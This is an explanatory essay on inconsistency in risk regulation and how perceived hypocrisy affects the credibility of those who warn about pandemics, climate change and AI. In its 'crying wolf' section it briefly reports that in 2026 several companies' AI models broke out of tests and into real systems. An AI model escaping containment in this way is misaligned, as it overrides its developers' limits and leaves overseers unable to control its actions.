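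Bostrom and Ord propose testing for status quo bias by asking someone who thinks changing a quantity in one direction would be bad whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. Few possible levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. Someone who cannot explain it is probably favouring the status quo for its own sake.

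A regulator might tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic, and oppose both doubling and halving that limit. A calculation of costs and benefits would be a good reason for this position. It would not be enough to say that the nuclear industry uses the same limit, unless someone had worked out that limit for a similar danger. Regulators often seem to borrow limits in this way, so many would struggle with the test.

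Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to pass the reversal test. One is to show that the burden of switching would outweigh the benefits, which may be why the United States has not adopted metric units. Another is to argue that a change risks large losses for small gains, though an uncertain change may also turn out better than anyone expected. A third is to argue from evolution that, for example, the human heart is probably about the right size for the body because natural selection would have weeded out worse sizes. That reasoning works only if conditions have stayed much the same, selection has had time to reach the best result, and it has favored what people now care about.

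Starr's appeal to trial, error and correction applies the same argument to society and needs similar conditions. Aviation comes fairly close to meeting them, since crashes are visible and investigators can learn from each one. Civilisation-scale catastrophes do not, because people may not survive the first error to correct it. A long history of tolerating such a risk is therefore poor evidence that the tolerated level is right.

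The test is less useful when the present level is zero. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the number can't go any lower. Someone who opposes making the first one can't be accused of picking an arbitrary point in the middle of a range, and zero is the best number if each extra organism would only add danger.

### Poor practice or different risks

An uneven record of past decisions might mean that the demand for consistency is too strict, that governments have regulated badly, or that the risks were never comparable. All three explanations are partly true, but they apply to different parts of the evidence.

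Demanding the same level of precaution for every risk seems too strict. Hammitt and colleagues needed about a year to compile and organise their list, and another to categorise the risks and score 100 of them. To score a risk, they only had to decide which of two governments was stricter. A government that had to justify its rules for each of 2,878 risks against all the others would have little time left to regulate. So it is not a serious failing that neither Europe nor the United States follows a general pattern, especially as some of the variation may come from judging each risk on its merits.

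The spread in the cost of saving a life-year is harder to excuse. Sykes's point that some dangers cost more to control than others justifies different rules, but not this spread. A regulator following his reasoning would stop early where safety was expensive, so the last dollar spent would save about as much life in one field as in another. Medians describe typical measures rather than the last dollar spent, and the cheapest medical measures may already reach everyone who needs them. Even so, spending $5.4 million per life-year on phosphorus plants while cheaper measures go unfunded looks like poor practice.

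Part of the gap may still be justified. Cost per life-year leaves out illness that doesn't kill and damage to rivers and wildlife, which toxin controls also prevent. Patients usually agree to their treatment, whereas people rarely agree to breathe a factory's emissions, and judging by Starr's figures, the public cares a great deal about that difference. But if lack of consent justifies spending more on toxin control, it also justifies expensive protection against escaped viruses and uncontrolled AI systems, because most of the people they could kill have not agreed to the risk either.

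## How perceived inconsistency affects the credibility of people who warn of risks

Few people can check whether a virus might escape from a laboratory or an AI system might escape human control, so most depend on risk advocates, the people and organisations that publicly warn of a risk and ask for precautions against it. Critics often respond to these advocates by pointing to an inconsistency, such as a climate scientist's flying to conferences. How much the inconsistency should count depends on whether the advocate offers an argument or only their word.

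### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a virologist calls for a moratorium on certain experiments but continues to run them herself. If her case rests on a calculation from accident records, rejecting it because of her conduct is an ad hominem fallacy. If she offers only her judgement that the experiments are dangerous, her word is the evidence, so it is reasonable to ask how reliable her word is.

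An invented example shows how much this can matter. Before anybody speaks, the chance that an activity is dangerous is 10%. Maya warns about 90% of dangerous activities and 10% of safe ones. If she warns about this one, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Tom also warns about 90% of dangerous activities, but he warns about 60% of safe ones too. After his warning the chance is only

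(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

Tom may be sincere, and he misses no more dangers than Maya does. But his warning carries little information because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger. If the danger is a pandemic, though, a rise in its probability from 10% to 14% may still be worth acting on.

An inconsistency should reduce trust in a warner if it suggests that their warnings depend on something other than danger. Someone who condemns every risky experiment in a rival country and none at home probably warns too often about foreign experiments and too rarely about domestic ones. A climate scientist's high heating bill is a much weaker reason for distrust. One household's emissions make almost no difference to the climate, so a person can be certain of the danger and still live in a large, draughty house.

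Philosophers who write about expertise also distinguish believing what experts report from following what they recommend. Recommendations require weighing harms against benefits, so an expert who weighs them differently from case to case may give unreliable advice while still reporting the facts accurately.

### Climate scientists who use a lot of energy

In surveys published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to imagine a leading climate researcher giving a talk on saving energy, and varied the description of the researcher's own habits. The sample was about 3,000 people according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), but almost 5,000 according to Grist's *People don't trust hypocritical climate scientists, study finds*. High energy use at home damaged the researcher's credibility more than frequent flying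 did, although flying adds much more to a researcher's emissions, according to Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*. Buying carbon offsets repaired only part of the damage.

In a second paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber recruited 3,646 people online. This time the imaginary researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his home, he described either a modest one with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher averaged 0.51 and the extravagant one 0.07. Support for his policy, on a five-point scale, was about 0.2 points lower when he was extravagant. For renewable energy the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

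The drop in credibility probably exaggerates how much people's trust in his science fell. Participants rated six statements about him, one of which was that his behaviour was consistent with his advice. Anyone who had understood the story would rate that statement differently for the two men. Moving from full agreement to full disagreement on it alone would lower the score by 0.33, out of a total drop of 0.44. The effect on policy support is more informative. It was only a twentieth of the scale, so participants seem to have judged the proposal largely separately from the man.

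Attari and colleagues also report that the share of people intending to save energy at home rose from 32% among those who found the researcher least credible to 92% among those who found him most credible. This does not prove that credibility caused the intention, since people who already want to save energy may be more inclined to believe someone who recommends it. The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and the study did not check what they did afterwards. Attari and colleagues do cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a 2018 study by Kraft-Todd and others which found that people promoting solar panels were far more persuasive if they had installed panels themselves.

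Researchers can regain lost credibility by changing their behavior. In a further experiment, 1,772 people found a researcher who had once used a lot of energy but had since cut back about as credible as one who had always used little, even when the reform was only partial.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites for deceiving others about their own conduct, because condemning a bad act implies that one does not commit it. They reported five studies and found that condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than directly claiming not to do it. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought worse of someone who secretly downloaded music illegally if that person had condemned the practice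 than if they had falsely denied doing it.

The most useful result for risk advocates is that participants did not negatively judge "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit to doing it themselves, though their conduct contradicted their values as much as other hypocrites' did. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help.

This seems to conflict with the climate experiments, in which the researcher lost credibility even though he told the audience about his large house. Timing may partly explain the difference, because he admitted it only when asked, after telling everyone else to use less. The two teams also measured different things. People may forgive an honest hypocrite as a person but still doubt that his advice is practical, since he does not follow it.

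### Advocacy and party loyalty

Many scientists fear that advocating a policy will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this with a sample of 1,235, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public*, using Facebook posts by a fictional scientist described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. The six posts ranged from a bare report of carbon dioxide levels to calls for specific measures. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and then only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. The team suspected that people objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy. The experiment did not cover rallies or civil disobedience, and the climate scientist Simon Donner, whose commentary is quoted in *Public may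 be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the result as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

A Dutch experiment reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) gave 996 people a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, and others read one that urged everyone to act. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because they thought he cared more about society, although those who worried little about climate change tended to find him less credible than the neutral author. But the advocate also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden. This may have made him more credible, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the advocacy.

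Party loyalty damages credibility more. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Compared with a politically neutral scientist, a strongly Republican one was rated 39% less credible and a strongly Democratic one 11% less. The penalties were 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. A second sample of 2,000 showed the same pattern. Respondents mostly rated down scientists from the other party, and Republicans rather liked moderately Republican scientists.

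Journals can lose credibility too. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* describes an experiment in which telling people about the endorsement reduced their trust in both the journal and scientists. Supporters of Donald Trump also became less willing to read health information from *Nature*.

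These findings fit together reasonably well. A climate scientist who asks for limits on coal draws a conclusion that listeners expect from someone who believes the science. A scientist who shows loyalty to a party gives them a reason to suspect that his conclusions on many subjects depend on what his party wants, and he begins to look more like Tom in the earlier example.

### The June 2020 protests

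In spring 2020, many American health experts condemned protests against lockdowns because crowds would spread COVID-19. A few weeks later, after a police officer killed George Floyd, some of the same experts supported mass protests against racism. *Scientists caught between pandemic and protests* (Axios, 2020) reported accusations of a double standard. Some came from outside the political right. *The abrupt radical reversal in how public health experts now speak* (The Intercept, 2020) called the change a "180-degree reversal".

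The critics mainly cited an open letter, which more than 1,200 people signed, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Media Team With Trump to Disparage Public Health Experts* (2020). The signatories called racism a lethal public health problem and supported the marches as "vital to the national public health". They added that their support was not "a permissive stance on all gatherings", particularly protests against stay-at-home orders (quoted in Hot Air, 2020). Gigafact's *Did public health officials tell Black Lives Matter protesters not to worry* notes that the letter listed ways to make the marches safer and never called the risks minimal.

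The signatories could therefore have argued that the benefits of protests may differ, and that this is a relevant difference even though the virus spreads the same way at all of them. But they were experts on infection and knew much less about whether marches reduce racism. In *The Price When Public Health Professionals Get Political Is Lost Credibility*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2020) observed that poverty caused by lockdowns was a public health issue too. Anyone who counts the indirect health benefits of protests against racism also has to count those of protests against lockdowns, even if they are smaller.

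Sandman's more serious complaint is that many experts changed what they said about the risk itself. They stressed that the virus spreads poorly outdoors, which they had rarely mentioned when they disliked an outdoor event. An expert could make the letter's value judgement and still be trusted on the facts. Selective reporting of the facts undermines that trust, because it gives listeners reason to think that warnings depend on whether the expert approves of an event rather than on how dangerous it is.

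Sandman was sure that the profession had lost credibility, and that people who were tired of precautions would use the episode as an excuse to drop them. He may be right, and resentment has lasted. In June 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason published an article about the episode titled *This Was the Moment the COVID-19 Experts Betrayed Us*. But no published study appears to have isolated the letter's effect on trust. Researchers who surveyed Americans repeatedly between April and October 2020 saw trust in public institutions fall quickly, but many other things happened in those months, including a presidential campaign.

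### False alarms and changes of advice

Weather forecasting provides better evidence of what happens when warnings fail to come true. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The most likely explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, although the study did not observe their decisions.

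In 2015 the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide whether to treat a town's roads before a possible frost. Volunteers trusted advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change their decisions. Giving them the probability of frost helped more. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost is not wrong just because the night stays warm, and a listener who knows the figure can see that.

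People also lose trust when advice changes. In one experiment during the pandemic, Americans who read inconsistent statements by President Trump found the government less credible and paid less attention to official death projections. But Trump had at first played down the danger, so they may have been reacting to that rather than to the inconsistency. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* describes a better-controlled test, in which the changing advice came from scientists or health officials and the consistent and inconsistent versions had similar wording. Drawing attention to the changes had negative effects, but briefly telling people beforehand that advice might change overcame them.

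### Why audiences notice different inconsistencies

People notice only the inconsistencies in another person's judgements that matter to them, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that this depends on their worldview. In his account, people who favour equality and collective responsibility readily believe that industry is dangerous, while people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom tend to doubt it because accepting the danger would justify restricting activities they value.

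In 2011 Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,500 Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials, varying whether each scientist considered a risk high or low. The risks were climate change, nuclear waste disposal and the carrying of concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to accept a scientist as an expert if his conclusion suited their own worldview. This is partly reasonable, since someone already confident of an answer has some reason to doubt anyone who denies it. But it makes expert testimony of little use for settling the question, because each side tends to recognise only the experts who agree with it.

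The same habit probably affects charges of inconsistency. A defender of free enterprise may notice that an environmentalist calls warming catastrophic but opposes nuclear power. The environmentalist may notice that the defender distrusts climate models but trusts economic models of what a carbon tax would cost. Both criticisms could be fair, and each person would find it easy to explain away the other's.

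Kahan's team later tested whether reading about solar geoengineering and similar ideas would change how people received climate science. About 3,000 people in the United States and England assessed the same evidence about climate change, some after reading a news story about geoengineering and others after reading one about stricter limits on emissions. Those who had read about geoengineering were less divided by worldview over whether the science was valid. They were also slightly more concerned about warming than a control group, which counts against the fear that mentioning geoengineering makes people complacent. Kahan argues that individualists could accept the evidence without feeling that they had lost an argument about regulation, because geoengineering suggests human ingenuity rather than restraint.

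Worldview only partly explains distrust of experts. O'Shea and Ueda, in *Who is more likely to ignore experts' advice related to COVID-19*, found that individualists and social conservatives were more willing to support people who ignored experts, but so were people who felt they had low social status. Black respondents also trusted experts less. The political divide in trust varies by country too. Columbia University's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, which covers 26 countries, reports that the gaps are widest in richer democracies and English-speaking nations.

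### The crying wolf dispute about AI

Critics complain that people who warn about AI do not act on their warnings, and that the warnings do not come true. The second complaint became common as companies released one powerful model after another without disaster. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", since new systems kept arriving and the world had not ended.

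Past technology scares are a weak comparison for warnings about AI. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric cables, which did kill people, but neither group expected human extinction. When members of the public feared in 2008 that a particle collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists explained why it would not. With AI, many of the leading experts are themselves alarmed. The millennium bug is a popular example of a false alarm, but it caused little disruption partly because programmers had spent years repairing the software.

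Roose's complaint depends on specific predictions having failed, and critics have found few examples. OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Neither the 2023 letter calling for a pause nor that year's one-sentence statement on extinction gave a date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI might surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

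Advocates have a weaker defense when they say that a proposal is not a prediction. In 2023, some proposed requiring developers to withdraw models they could not prove trustworthy, including models no larger than ones already in public use. They had not said that such models would cause a catastrophe. But precautions impose burdens, and someone who keeps asking for them against systems that prove harmless gives listeners reason to suspect that many of the person's warnings are false. The advocate needs to show that the risk justified the burden on the evidence available at the time.

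How much a quiet period should count against a warner depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next few years at 10% and one who puts it at 1%. If nothing happens, the listener's credence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

If the first forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. Years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against people who were nearly certain one would happen in that time, and almost no evidence against people who thought it unlikely but worth preventing.

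Nobody would survive to see a warning of extinction confirmed, so a warner's record on that question can only get worse. Listeners have to judge warners by their smaller predictions instead. In 2026, several companies' models broke out of tests and into real systems. This supports people who had warned that developers might fail to contain their models, but it does not show that they are right about extinction.

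Critics mainly accuse AI companies of acting against their own warnings, as in the November 2026 statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about. But a company might sincerely fear a technology and still build it because it believes others would anyway, so the decision to build is weak evidence about whether the fear is real. Some company warnings are also weak evidence of fear, because a firm selling shares has legal reasons to list every serious risk in its prospectus, and would probably mention catastrophe even if it thought one remote. A researcher who resigns over a danger gives something up, which makes insincerity less likely, though the researcher can still be mistaken.

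None of the experiments described here tested warnings about AI, and apparently nobody has published one that varies an AI warner's consistency and measures trust. We can therefore only guess whether the chief executive of an AI laboratory loses as much credibility for seeming inconsistent as a climate scientist with a large house. The closest recent work studied the effects of warnings rather than the credibility of the people giving them. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which counts against the complaint that one warning crowds out another.

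### What risk advocates can do about it

One remedy is for advocates to state their rule in advance, as a developer does when it names a danger sign that would make it stop. The forewarning experiment gives some reason to expect that people will then accept a change of position. But a rule with conditions sounds less principled than an absolute one. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) found that people who take nuanced moral stances on honesty are penalized socially, and that communicators, including American officials, expect to be. Advocates may therefore be tempted to say "never" and make exceptions later, which exposes them to accusations of hypocrisy.

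Advocates can also name the risks that do not worry them and explain why. In the invented example, Maya's warning is more informative than Tom's only because she stays quiet about most safe activities, and listeners cannot know this unless they can see which activities she has considered and not warned about. A campaigner against dangerous pathogen research might explain why small geoengineering trials seem acceptable. Such reassurance is most convincing when the campaigner's own allies do not want to hear it. No experiment seems to have tested this remedy, and someone who dismisses a risk outside their field may be wrong about it.

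There is better evidence for admitting errors. Hypocrites in Jordan's studies escaped blame if they admitted doing the very thing they had condemned, and climate researchers who changed their habits recovered their credibility. This suggests that an AI company would do more good by admitting that it is speeding up a dangerous race than by admitting other faults, and would probably do more still by slowing down. Admitting a mistaken forecast is different because it concerns competence as well as honesty. The nearest evidence is about admitting uncertainty, which seems to raise trust in science on average but has lowered it in some studies. According to the plan for *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, such results are hard to compare because research designs differ. The plan proposes testing 20 approaches on Americans at once.

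The last remedy is to keep to one's expertise. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who considered it more acceptable to give opinions within their field than outside it. Sandman gives similar advice but recognises a grey area in which a scientist moves from a finding to the policies that might follow from it. Risk advocates can hardly avoid this area. Deciding whether to restrict an experiment requires judgements about politics, economics and the value of lives as well as about viruses. Nobody is an expert in all of these, so nobody would recommend anything if every specialist kept strictly to their own subject.

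A more practical version is to label which parts of a claim are factual and which are value judgments. In June 2020 an epidemiologist could have said that a crowd of a given size carries the same risk whatever cause it supports, and then added, as a citizen, that this cause was worth the risk. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone lowered trust in scientists only when it clashed with what the audience expected of them, and not when the scientists were open about their motives.

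These remedies will help least with listeners who reject the conclusion for other reasons. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study that tried several short messages designed to raise conservatives' trust in scientists, and none worked. Kahan's geoengineering experiment suggests that such listeners may respond better to a wider choice of precautions. For example, an advocate who thinks frontier AI is dangerous could present stronger defences for computer networks alongside limits on development, as long as they believe both are worth having.
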